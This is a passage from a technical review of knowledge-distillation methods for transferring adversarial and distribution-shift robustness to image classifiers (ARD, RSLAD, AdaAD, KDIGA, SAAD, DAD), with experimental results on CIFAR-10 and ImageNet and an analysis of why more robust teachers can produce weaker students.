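Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD) gives the student a second target for when the teacher is unreliable. A robust teacher is trained on attacks against itself, and Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that it misclassifies more of the attacks made against the student as distillation goes on. IAD therefore adds a term $\mathrm{KL}(s(x'), s(x))$, which pulls the student's output on the attacked image towards its own output on the clean one. The term has weight $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha=t_y(x')^{0.1}$ and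 $t_y(x')$ is the probability that the teacher gives the true class on the attacked image. The weight is only 0.07 when that probability is 0.5, and 0.37 when it is 0.01. The term is used only after a warm-up period, because the student's early predictions are no better than the teacher's. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher of another ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.7% for the teacher, 48.1% for an ARD student and 48.7% for an IAD student, a small gain of 0.6 percentage points over ARD.

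Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (AdaAD), from Huang and colleagues, lets the target change with the image. Its attack searches for the point where student and teacher disagree most, and the student then matches the teacher at that same point:

$$\min_{s}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x+\delta),\,t(x+\delta)\big).$$

AdaAD needs gradients through the teacher as well as the student, so each attack step takes more compute. But the student no longer has to give one fixed answer across the whole neighbourhood of an input, a requirement that Huang and colleagues blame for the loss of clean accuracy in earlier methods. With a WideResNet teacher that had 57.7% AutoAttack accuracy, a ResNet-18 trained with AdaAD reached 51.4%, against 48.7% for RSLAD and 48.1% for ARD. It also had the highest clean accuracy of the three (85.6%).

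AdaAD can also use a much larger perturbation limit during training. When Huang and colleagues raised the limit from 8/255 to 32/255, clean accuracy barely changed and AutoAttack accuracy, still measured at 8/255, rose to 54.2%. All the other methods fell below 40%. Perturbations this large can change an image so much that its original label or soft label is no longer a sensible target, whereas AdaAD uses the teacher's prediction for the changed image. The teacher's part in the attack seems essential, since *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) reports that AdaAD's robustness drops significantly if the attack uses the student alone.

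Robust teachers are less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, and their students inherit this weakness. Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation (MTARD) therefore adds an ordinary teacher to the robust one. The two teachers' signals conflict, so an extended version in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) adjusts the balance between them during training, using the entropy of the teachers' outputs and the size of the student's losses. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) reports that MTARD has high clean accuracy but is seldom the most robust method. Zhu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with AKD², which also uses one robust and one ordinary teacher. With a robust teacher trained using TRADES, AKD² gave a ResNet-18 83.5% clean and 48.5% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10,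 while ARD with the robust teacher alone gave 81.5% and 49.9%.

### Matching input gradients

All the methods since ARD attack the student during training. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, asked whether a student could learn how its teacher behaves around an image without leaving the image. They match the two networks' input gradients, which measure how the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. PGD follows the same gradients, so a student with its teacher's gradients should also have its resistance to small attacks. The method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), uses the loss

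$$\lambda_1\mathrm{CE}\big(y,s(x)\big)+\lambda_2T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s^T(x),t^T(x)\big)+\lambda_3\big\|\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}(y,s(x))-\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}(y,t(x))\big\|_2.$$

Shao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Suppose no perturbation of size up to $\delta$ changes the teacher's prediction on any image in the dataset. Then none changes the student's prediction either, provided that two assumptions hold. The student must be perfect, meaning that its loss is exactly zero on every image. And both networks must be locally linear, so that within distance $\delta$ of each image their raw class scores $z$ are exact linear functions of the pixels. The proof is then one line. For any permitted perturbation $\varepsilon$,

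$$z_s(x+\varepsilon)=z_s(x)+\varepsilon^\top\nabla z_s(x)=z_t(x)+\varepsilon^\top\nabla z_t(x)=z_t(x+\varepsilon).$$

Ordinary distillation would guarantee only that $z_s(x)$ and $z_t(x)$ agree, which leaves the student free to change its answer just beside the image.

The step in the middle has a gap. It needs the gradient of every class score to match, but the loss compares only one weighted sum of these gradients,

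$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=\sum_k\big(p_k-\mathbf 1[k=y]\big)\nabla z_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. With two classes that is enough, because the sum fixes how the difference between the two scores changes, and this difference decides the prediction. With three or more, individual gradients can differ while the sum stays the same. A truly perfect student would also have zero cross-entropy, which makes every coefficient in the sum zero, so the comparison would contain no information at all. And even without these problems, the theorem would cover only the images in the dataset.

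A second result drops both assumptions. It bounds the difference between the student's and the teacher's losses under attack by the sum of three terms: how far each network departs from linearity, their losses on the clean image, and $\delta$ times the distance between their input gradients. Shao and colleagues measured the students' departures from linearity on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The average was 21.7 after ordinary training, 10.3 after clean distillation, 4.9 after KDIGA and 3.0 after ARD. Students that departed less from linearity were more robust, but the bound is too loose to guarantee anything, since a model that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3.

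In practice, gradient matching greatly improves robustness to very small perturbations. On ImageNet, Shao and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18. Under PGD with a limit of 0.003 of the brightness range (less than 1/255), robust accuracy was 59.4% for the teacher, 1.5% for a student trained by clean distillation and 37.5% for one trained with KDIGA. At a limit of 0.01, the KDIGA student fell to 9.2%, while the teacher scored 49.0%. Gradients at the original image seem to be poor predictors of how the model behaves under larger perturbations.

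KDIGA also worked across architectures. The team used the same ResNet-50 as teacher to fine-tune a vision transformer that others had pretrained. The transformer's AutoAttack accuracy at 0.003 rose from 6.0% to 32.6%, and its clean accuracy stayed at about 77.7%, well above the teacher's 63.1%.

On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, a MobileNetV2 student of a TRADES WideResNet had a robust accuracy of 6.0% after clean distillation, 17.8% with KDIGA, 20.7% with ARD and 27.5% with both methods combined. These figures are low because every student's training loss put half its weight on the true labels, which kept clean accuracy above 90%. KDIGA came close to ARD without generating adversarial examples, but in a setting that suits ARD poorly.

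### How much comes from the teacher

Goldblum and colleagues' experiments with MobileNetV2 let us separate the teacher's contribution from that of the attacks used in training. All figures are robust accuracies under a 20-step PGD attack, with a ResNet-18 teacher.

| Student's training images | Ordinary teacher | Robust teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 38.2% |
| Attacked (ARD) | 44.6% | 50.2% |

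When the student trains on clean images, its robustness depends entirely on having a robust teacher. If it trains on attacked images instead, replacing an ordinary teacher with a robust one adds only 5.6 points to its robust accuracy. Adversarial training without any teacher reaches 46.9%, which is 3.3 points lower than with the robust teacher but still more than nine tenths of the student's final robust accuracy.

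A teacher with no robustness can produce a student with 44.6% robustness because ARD runs the teacher only on clean images. An ordinary network is usually right on these, so its soft labels are a reasonable substitute for the true ones. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) finds that RSLAD students also keep some robustness with ordinary teachers. The paper's own method, AKD, instead uses the teacher's output on the attacked image, where an ordinary teacher's errors destroy the student's robustness.

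Zi and colleagues tested RSLAD on a ResNet-18 with three kinds of soft label, which helps separate the sources of its gain. Labels from an ordinary teacher gave 42.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, worse than adversarial training with true labels (45.8%). Labels from a robust teacher gave 51.5%. Label smoothing, which uses no teacher and spreads a little of the true class's probability evenly over the other classes, gave 47.9%. Of the 5.7 points that RSLAD gained over adversarial training, about two may therefore come from softer labels and longer training, and the remaining 3.6 from the information in the robust teacher's probabilities. By the last epoch, however, the student trained on smoothed labels had fallen to 43.9%, while the robust teacher's student still had 51.3%, so part of the teacher's benefit is preventing this late decline.

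The share of robustness attributed to the teacher also depends on the baseline. In the same experiment, RSLAD gains 2.3 points over TRADES. AdaAD's best ResNet-18 reaches 54.2%, about five points above TRADES. For a ResNet-50, *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) lists 52.6% under PGD for both TRADES and RSLAD, so the teacher did not improve that network's robustness, though it raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points. A stronger teacher may not help, because beyond some point the student's robustness can fall as the teacher's rises.

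Part of KDIGA's effect also doesn't depend on a robust teacher. With an ordinary vision transformer as teacher, a ResNet-18 student reached 25.0% AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of size 0.003, although the transformer itself scored only 6.0%. The robust ResNet-50 teacher scored 42.5%, about seven times as high, but raised the student's accuracy only to 31.9%. Most of the student's robustness must have come from KDIGA's gradient term itself, probably because it discourages the steep, noisy gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18.

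*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) summarizes recent research by describing adversarial training as the real source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way to transfer it. That description fits clean distillation from the right teacher, where only the teacher has been adversarially trained. In ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD, the student's robustness comes mainly from its own adversarial training, and the teacher improves the labels used in that training.

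### Images, attacks and cost

Distilling robustness therefore still requires a transfer set from the task, which in the CIFAR-10 experiments was the same 50,000 images used to train the teachers. Data-free distillation tries to avoid this by generating the transfer set. Most of the methods also need new adversarial examples for every batch, as ordinary adversarial training does.

Generating the attacks takes up most of ARD's computing time. On one GPU, Goldblum and colleagues needed about 5 hours for clean distillation into MobileNetV2 and 41 hours for ARD, as long as adversarial training. A faster version of ARD, which uses each gradient calculation for both the attack and the update, also took about 5 hours. With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, it reached 37.1% robust accuracy, compared with 21.7% for clean distillation from the same teacher.

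ProARD saves time by training many students at once. Mousavi and colleagues start from one large robust network whose layers can be made narrower or removed, which gives more than $10^{19}$ possible smaller networks that share its weights. In each training step, the full network teaches a few of these using the RSLAD loss. When the small networks were sampled at random, even the most accurate one was about 13 points less accurate than an ordinary robust ResNet-50. ProARD instead varies the width first, then also the depth, and finally the number of channels inside each block. A developer can then pick a network for a particular device without further training. For 50 devices, ProARD took a sixtieth of the computing time of 50 separate RSLAD runs.

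The selected networks were about as robust as separately distilled ones. Under a 20-step PGD attack, ProARD's ResNet scored 54.2% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 52.6% and 26.5% for RSLAD's. ProARD's networks had somewhat more parameters, and the team did not test them with AutoAttack.

Other recent work changes how much each class or image counts. Robust accuracy varies widely between classes, and an attacker can concentrate on the weak ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, found that sharper labels for hard classes and softer labels for easy ones reduce the gap. When they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with such labels, robust accuracy rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on one of the two hardest CIFAR-10 classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the other, while the average over all classes rose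 from 52.1% to 52.4%. Their distillation method automates this by giving each class its own temperature, which falls when the student makes more errors on that class. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) adjusts the weight of individual images instead.

*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) creates two altered versions of each image, one that attacks the student and one that the teacher handles well, and trains the student on both. It reports higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the other student methods it compared, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with two student architectures.

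Distillation can also contribute to certified robustness, a stronger kind that requires a proof that no perturbation within the limit can change the prediction. AutoAttack can't provide such a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) combines training for certified robustness with distillation from an adversarially trained teacher. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, the teacher had 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack but a certified accuracy of about zero. The student had 68.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 65.1%, which could not have come from the teacher alone. Clean accuracy fell from the teacher's 88.7% to 79.2%, and at 8/255 it fell by almost twenty points.

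## Why a more robust teacher can produce a weaker student

A small network can end up less robust when it is distilled from a more robust teacher. Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to distil each of six CIFAR-10 teachers into a ResNet-18. Among the four weaker teachers, whose AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 49.2% to 53.1%, the strongest produced the best student, at 51.5%. The two strongest teachers, at 56.9% and 57.2%, produced students with only 50.5% and 50.3%. Zi and colleagues called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, in which a teacher beyond some size becomes too complex for the student to learn.

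The evidence for that explanation was weak. All six students were within 1.3 points of each other, and the two strongest teachers came from another research group with a different training recipe, so the teachers differed in more than size.

### Top-ranked teachers that do harm

Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung ran a larger comparison in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (December 2025). They distilled 15 teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard into a ResNet-18, using six methods, including ARD and RSLAD. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher had 46.46% AutoAttack accuracy. Every teacher had at least 55.5%, but for five of them, the students' average accuracy over the six methods was below the TRADES baseline.

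The most robust teacher, the record-setting network of Bartoldson and colleagues, scored 73.7%, but its students averaged 43.2%. The best students, at 51.9%, came from a teacher that scored 56.9%, the second-lowest of the 15. In the published figures, the correlation between a teacher's robustness and the average robustness of its students is about −0.33.

Capacity can't be the whole explanation. Four of the teachers had the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, but their students' averages ranged from 41.8% to 48.5%. Another teacher was a ResNet-18, the same size as its students, and they still averaged only 45.4%.

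Whether a student does worse than it would without a teacher depends on the baseline, though. Standard adversarial training without a teacher gave 40.9%, and even the worst teacher's students averaged slightly more. The harm also depends on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small training images, all six methods beat TRADES by more than four points when the teacher was strong.

### Confident labels and robust overfitting

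The weak students had been better earlier in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, described this problem in ordinary adversarial training and called it robust overfitting. Their network's robust error rose from 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut to 51.4% at the end of training, although its loss on attacked training images kept falling.

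Only good teachers prevent this decline. The table shows RSLAD results for four teachers, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it. The fourth column shows how far the student's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack falls from its best epoch to its last. The final column is a measure of transferability, explained below.

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's late decline | Transferable images |
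|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.4 points | 20% |
| Rebuffi | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.2 points | 68% |
| Gowal | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.0 points | 15% |
| Chen | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.2 points | 98% |

The Rebuffi and Gowal teachers are almost equally robust, but their students differ in robustness by ten points. Lee and Chung noticed a difference in the teachers' confidence. On images attacked to fool the student, the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers usually gave almost all their probability to the right answer, while the other two spread theirs more widely.

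To test whether confidence itself harms the student, they mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs. They measured how much the student's predictions under attack depended on which half of the training data it had seen. This dependence rose steadily as the labels became more confident. Since the teacher was otherwise the same, I find this better evidence that confidence is the cause than the comparison between teachers.

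A fully confident soft label is the same as the true label, so distillation from a very confident teacher should work roughly as well as adversarial training without a teacher. As expected, ARD with the Gowal teacher produced a student with 40.8% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 40.9% for standard adversarial training.

### Attacks that transfer

Lee and Chung's first study traces the confidence to a mismatch between attacks. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation that attacks the student on an image $x$, and $\delta_T$ the one that attacks the teacher. The image is a transferable adversarial sample if the student's perturbation moves the teacher's output $t$ closer to its output under its own attack than to its clean output:

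$$\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,t(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,t(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

Suppose a teacher gives a clean photograph of a truck a probability of 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "car", and its own attack changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. If the student's attack changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the teacher's prediction has a divergence of 0.31 from its clean prediction and 0.08 from its prediction under its own attack, so the image is transferable. If the student's attack changes them only to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergences are 0.01 and 0.43, and the image is not transferable.

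The share of transferable images predicts a student's robustness far better than the teacher's robustness does. Across the 15 teachers, its correlation with the average student's accuracy is about 0.94. However, measuring it requires attacking an RSLAD student that has already been trained, so it is easier to use for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one.

It is less clear that these images make distillation succeed. With the Bartoldson teacher, Lee and Chung first trained a student on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs. Continuing on only the 4,839 transferable images then gave 44.0% AutoAttack accuracy, continuing on the other 45,161 gave 43.1%, and continuing on all 50,000 gave 44.4%. The transferable images helped much more per image, but none of the three students reached the TRADES baseline.

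Their remedy, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), keeps every image and changes its weight in the loss. The weight is the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image,

$$w=-\sum_k t_k(x+\delta_S)\ln t_k(x+\delta_S),$$

which is near zero when the teacher is certain and largest when it considers all classes equally likely. Entropy is only a rough stand-in for transferability, but it requires no separate attack on the teacher.

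With the Gowal teacher, SAAD reached 50.4%, compared with 44.8% for the best earlier method. Part of that gain comes from averaging the student's weights over the later epochs, which the earlier methods did not do. When Lee and Chung added averaging to all of them, the best reached 48.2%, so the rest of SAAD accounts for about 2.2 of the 5.6 points. With a teacher that already worked well, SAAD's gain was only 0.1 points. Choosing such a teacher also worked better than using SAAD to compensate for a poorly matched one. Ordinary distillation from a 57.7% teacher gave 52.6%, while SAAD with the 73.7% Bartoldson teacher gave 50.3%.

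The improved robustness carried over only partly to new conditions. The student distilled from the Gowal teacher with SAAD had 35.4% robust accuracy on shifted images and 27.2% against six types of attack it had not been trained on. Both figures were higher than those of any earlier distillation method in the comparison.

### Images a small network cannot learn robustly

The first study did not explain why some teachers are confident where their confidence hurts the student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) look for the explanation in particular training images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They then attacked each network, at its peak robust accuracy, on all 50,000 training images. They counted an image as robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60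 networks misclassified it under attack.

There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks therefore succeeded on at least 7,400 of the images that every MobileNet failed on, so wrong labels can't explain most of those failures.

Researchers already suspected that hard images cause robust overfitting. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack. A ResNet-18 trained on the 10,000 easiest did not overfit, while one trained on the 10,000 hardest overfitted severely. They treated difficulty as a property of the image and the attack, hardly dependent on architecture. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that image rankings from two architectures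 were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.78. These findings are compatible with Lee and Chung's counts if largely the same images are harder for every network, but some networks can learn harder images than others.

While other work started from hard images, *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) also considered the opposite kind as a possible cause, images whose loss is too small for the strength of the attack.

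The most direct evidence that a network memorises its unlearnable images comes from a test with random labels. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of ResNet-18's unlearnable images and repeated adversarial training. The network still fitted nearly all of these images under attack, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images greatly reduced that accuracy. The network had apparently learned nothing from the correct labels of the unlearnable images that helped on the test set.

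### A model with two features

Lee and Chung then prove, in a simplified setting, how a teacher's confidence can turn such images into a problem. Each example has a label $y=\pm1$ and consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal and the others contain random noise. In learnable examples the signal is $\alpha y\mathbf u$, and in unlearnable ones it is $\alpha y\mathbf v$, where $\mathbf u$ and $\mathbf v$ are perpendicular directions and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. The student is a two-layer network with filters $\mathbf w_r$, whose output simplifies to

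$$f(X)=\sum_r\sum_p\langle \mathbf w_r,\mathbf x_p\rangle^3,$$

summed over filters $r$ and patches $p$. To represent limited capacity, the filters must stay perpendicular to $\mathbf v$, so the student can't detect that feature at all.

Both teachers are robust and confident on learnable examples. The "good" teacher ignores $\mathbf v$ and gives each label a probability of one half on unlearnable examples. The "bad" teacher uses $\mathbf v$ and is confident there too, which makes it the more capable network.

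Let $q$ be the teacher's probability for the true label, and let $z=yf(X)$ be the student's output on the attacked example, positive when correct. The slope of the distillation loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}-q,$$

the student's probability for the true label minus the teacher's. On learnable examples, $q$ is close to 1. The student picks up $\mathbf u$, its own probability approaches 1, and the slope vanishes.

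On an unlearnable example, the student starts with $z$ near 0 and a probability near one half. The good teacher's $q$ is also one half, so the slope is almost zero. The bad teacher's $q$ is close to 1, so the slope is about −1/2 and training keeps increasing $z$. The student can't use $\mathbf v$ to raise $z$, and the rest of the example is noise, so the filters align with those particular noise patches. Because of the cube, this alignment grows faster as the filters' response to the noise increases. An attacker can later add the memorised noise pattern to a new input and overwhelm the signal from $\mathbf u$.

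By the theorem, the student learns $\mathbf u$ from either teacher with high probability. With the good teacher, the student's response to noise stays at its initial level and its robust test error tends to zero, even if training lasts longer than memorisation takes with the bad teacher. With the bad teacher, the student memorises the noise in at least one unlearnable example, and its robust test error is at least about one half. Adversarial training without a teacher fails in the same way if the data include unlearnable examples and succeeds if they don't.

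The result needs strong assumptions:

- For $N$ training examples, each patch has at least about $N^2$ dimensions, and the number of unlearnable examples grows no faster than the logarithm of the dimension.
- The signal is strong relative to the noise, and the attack is too weak to erase it.
- Training runs long enough for memorisation to happen, and the teachers' confidence is extreme.
- The test error covers only new examples of the learnable kind, since the student could do no better than guess on the others.

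During training, the attacker can change only the signal patch, while at test time it can change anything. Lee and Chung regard this as an idealisation that makes failure more telling. But it also means the student never trains against the kind of attack that defeats it, which could make the failure easier to produce than in practice.

Real networks fail in a similar way. By the end of ordinary adversarial training, a ResNet-18 had lost its robustness on about 10% of the test images, but it still classified more than 95% of those images correctly without an attack. It had kept the useful features, but attacks could more easily stop it from relying on them.

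### Testing the explanation

If unlearnable images cause the weaker students, a teacher's confidence should matter less when there are fewer of these images. Lee and Chung varied the attack limit in training and testing, which changes how many images a ResNet-18 can't learn. They compared students of the uncertain Chen teacher with students of the confident Gowal teacher.

| Attack limit | Unlearnable images | Robust accuracy, Chen's student | Robust accuracy, Gowal's student |
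|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.0% | 65.5% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.4% | 52.3% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.5% | 41.9% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.1% | 35.3% |

The gap grows from 0.7 points to 13.6 and then levels off. Another experiment replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As that share rose, the student of the Gowal teacher overfitted more, while the student of the Chen teacher remained stable.

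These results suggest a way to choose a teacher before distilling. A developer adversarially trains one reference network, collects the training images that the network at its peak gets wrong under attack, and measures each candidate teacher's average entropy on them. Across a wide range of RobustBench teachers, this entropy correlated with the student's robust accuracy at above 0.9. The maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.30. In a comparison across five distillation methods, students of a teacher with an entropy of 0.06 averaged 40.7% under AutoAttack, while students of one with 1.88 averaged 50.6%. The low-entropy teacher was itself more robust, at 66.1% against 57.7%.

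The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the unlearnable images, because a teacher that is uncertain about them may be less confident in general. The replacement experiment and the random-label test are better evidence that those images matter.

On this account, a teacher's robustness can transfer to a student when it relies on features the student can also represent. When the teacher relies on other features, its confident labels lead the student to memorise particular training images, and the result is worse than if the teacher had been unsure. A teacher that suits one student could therefore harm another that cannot represent the same features.

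The evidence on that last point is mixed. MobileNet-V2 has many more unlearnable images than ResNet-18, so confident teachers should hurt it more. In the first study, the Bartoldson teacher's students matched this prediction, falling short of TRADES by an average of 4.4 points for MobileNet-V2 and 3.3 for ResNet-18. With the Gowal teacher, the average shortfall was slightly larger for ResNet-18 (4.6 points) than for MobileNet-V2 (4.3).

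## Distilling robustness to natural shifts, and the inputs the student sees

CLIP acquired its robustness to natural shifts by training on 400 million captioned images. If that robustness is present in CLIP's outputs, a student might acquire it from a much smaller transfer set. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* with ImageNet, which is about 300 times smaller than CLIP's training set and contains hardly any drawings or paintings.

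### From CLIP to a student trained on ImageNet

The simplest version gives the student CLIP's soft labels on unmodified ImageNet photographs. The full method, discrete adversarial distillation (DAD), adds altered images. It makes them with a VQGAN, a network that describes an image using a fixed codebook of visual patterns and then redraws the image from that description. For each photograph, DAD takes four steps:

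1. Redraw the photograph with the VQGAN.
2. Change the pixels in the direction that most increases CLIP's error.
3. Redraw the result, so that the change survives only if it alters which patterns the VQGAN picks.
4. Keep the new image $\tilde x$ if CLIP still classifies it correctly.

With $s$ for the student's probabilities and $t$ for CLIP's, the student then minimises, up to weights on the terms,

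$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y,s(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x),t(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(s(\tilde x),t(\tilde x)\big).$$

The attack targets the frozen teacher, so the altered images can be made once and reused. Training takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training.

The student in the main experiment was ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer. Zhou and colleagues also trained it with each half of the method alone, either the teacher's labels or the augmentation, which helps separate their effects.

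| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher, standard augmentation | 79.9% | 67.9% | 39.5% | 29.2% | 19.0% |
| CLIP's soft labels, no altered images | 78.6% | 67.2% | 51.5% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| Altered images, no soft labels | 80.2% | 69.8% | 51.7% | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| Both (DAD) | 79.6% | 69.9% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 31.8% |
| CLIP itself | 79.9% | 72.9% | 87.7% | 61.6% | 64.2% |

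ImageNet accuracy is nearly the same in every row, so the differences on the shifted test sets are mostly differences in effective robustness. DAD closed about half of the student's gap to CLIP on renditions and sketches, 40% on ImageNetV2, and 28% on ImageNet-A.

On renditions, soft labels alone added 12.0 points, altered images alone added 12.2, and the two together added 25.6. The gain from soft labels alone is the most surprising, because the student became better at recognising paintings by learning how CLIP responds to photographs. On ImageNet-A, soft labels alone lowered the student's accuracy by 3 points, but adding them to the altered images raised it by 7.2.

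The augmentation depends on the teacher, CLIP, whose gradients determine how each image changes. Redrawing the images without this gradient-based perturbation gave only 49.3% accuracy on ImageNet-R.

It also matters which of the teacher's outputs the student is trained to match. ARD and RSLAD use the output of the teacher, CLIP, for the original image, while DAD, like AdaAD, uses the teacher's output for the altered one. Given the same altered images and the same teacher as DAD, ARD and RSLAD reached about 56% on ImageNet-R, nine points less than DAD.

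Smaller students also became more robust. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 51.6% on ImageNet-R and from 24.0% to 35.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, but fell by 0.4 points on ImageNet. A ResNet-34 gained 13.6 points on ImageNet-R but lost 2.9 on ImageNet, probably because it was too small to match CLIP closely.

The student's robustness has roughly the same limits as CLIP's. CLIP was trained on web images in many artistic styles, but it handles synthetic corruptions less well than some ImageNet models. DAD barely improved the student's relative error on ImageNet-C, from 54.5 to 53.2 (lower is better). DAT, an earlier method that uses the same kind of altered image but attacks the student instead of CLIP, reached 44.7. The DAD student scored zero under AutoAttack.

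Even with distillation, the student benefited from more varied training data of its own. When Zhou and colleagues started from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, DAD reached 72.1% on ImageNet-R, 51.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and 40.3% on ImageNet-A, 5 to 9 points higher on each, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with a bound on the student's error $r$ under a new distribution $P'$:

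$$r(P')\le r(P)+w(P',P)+\xi,$$

where $P$ is the training distribution, $w$ the distance between the two distributions and $\xi$ a term that depends on the sample size and the class of models. Augmentation helps, on this account, if it moves $P$ closer to $P'$. The team argues that a teacher with broader training produces images closer to the test sets. Their theorem doesn't prove this, though. It limits how much the images from two teachers can differ in their distance from a test set, without saying which teacher's images are closer. The better evidence is the experiment with altered images and no soft labels.

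### When the teacher knows no more than the student

CLIP had far broader training than its students. In *ShiftKD*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) benchmarked distillation without that advantage. Their main teacher, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, was trained for each task on the same kinds of data as its ResNet-18 student. The test data came from a different environment. In the PACS dataset, for example, the environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.

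| | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | CelebA-Blond | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student without a teacher | 76.0% | 63.5% | 34.4% | 83.9% | 11.0% |
| Student with plain distillation | 81.1% | 65.4% | 37.5% | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Teacher | 82.6% | 70.7% | 38.8% | 84.7% | 11.9% |

Plain distillation helped on all five datasets, most on PACS. None of the 15 more elaborate methods in this comparison had a higher average accuracy, and three that match internal features or relations between images (Fitnet, AB and RKD) did worse on average than training without a teacher. These are raw accuracies, so some of the gain may come from the student also being more accurate in distribution.

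ColorMNIST is the clear failure. It has two classes of handwritten digit, and colour predicts the class in the training data but usually indicates the wrong class in the test data. A model that relies on colour alone would score 10%. The teacher relied on colour, and so did every student.

A larger teacher did not reliably help. On PACS, a ResNeXt-50 teacher reached 83.3% accuracy, slightly above the ResNet-50, but plain distillation from the ResNeXt-50 produced a student with 78.8% accuracy, down from 81.1%.

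### A robust teacher and a misleading transfer set

A student can also learn a shortcut that its teacher ignores. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, distilled ordinary ImageNet networks into small students that told apart five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the training images, using the same digit for every bird of a kind (0 for spoonbills, 1 for flamingos and so on). The digits were random in the test images. The teachers had never trained on the digits and classified at least 97% of these test images correctly.

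| Teacher and student | Outputs only, no digits | Outputs only, digits on every image | SubDistill, digits on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a smaller ResNet-18 | 90.8% | 45.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet-101 to MobileNetV4 | 90.0% | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9% | 24.0% | 58.3% |

Guessing would score 20%, so the last student in the outputs-only column had learned almost nothing about birds. Its teacher's soft labels were all correct, but on the training images a student could match them about as well using the digit as using the bird, and digits are easier to learn. The transfer set had no images where the digit and bird disagreed, and only on such images would the teacher's outputs have shown its robustness.

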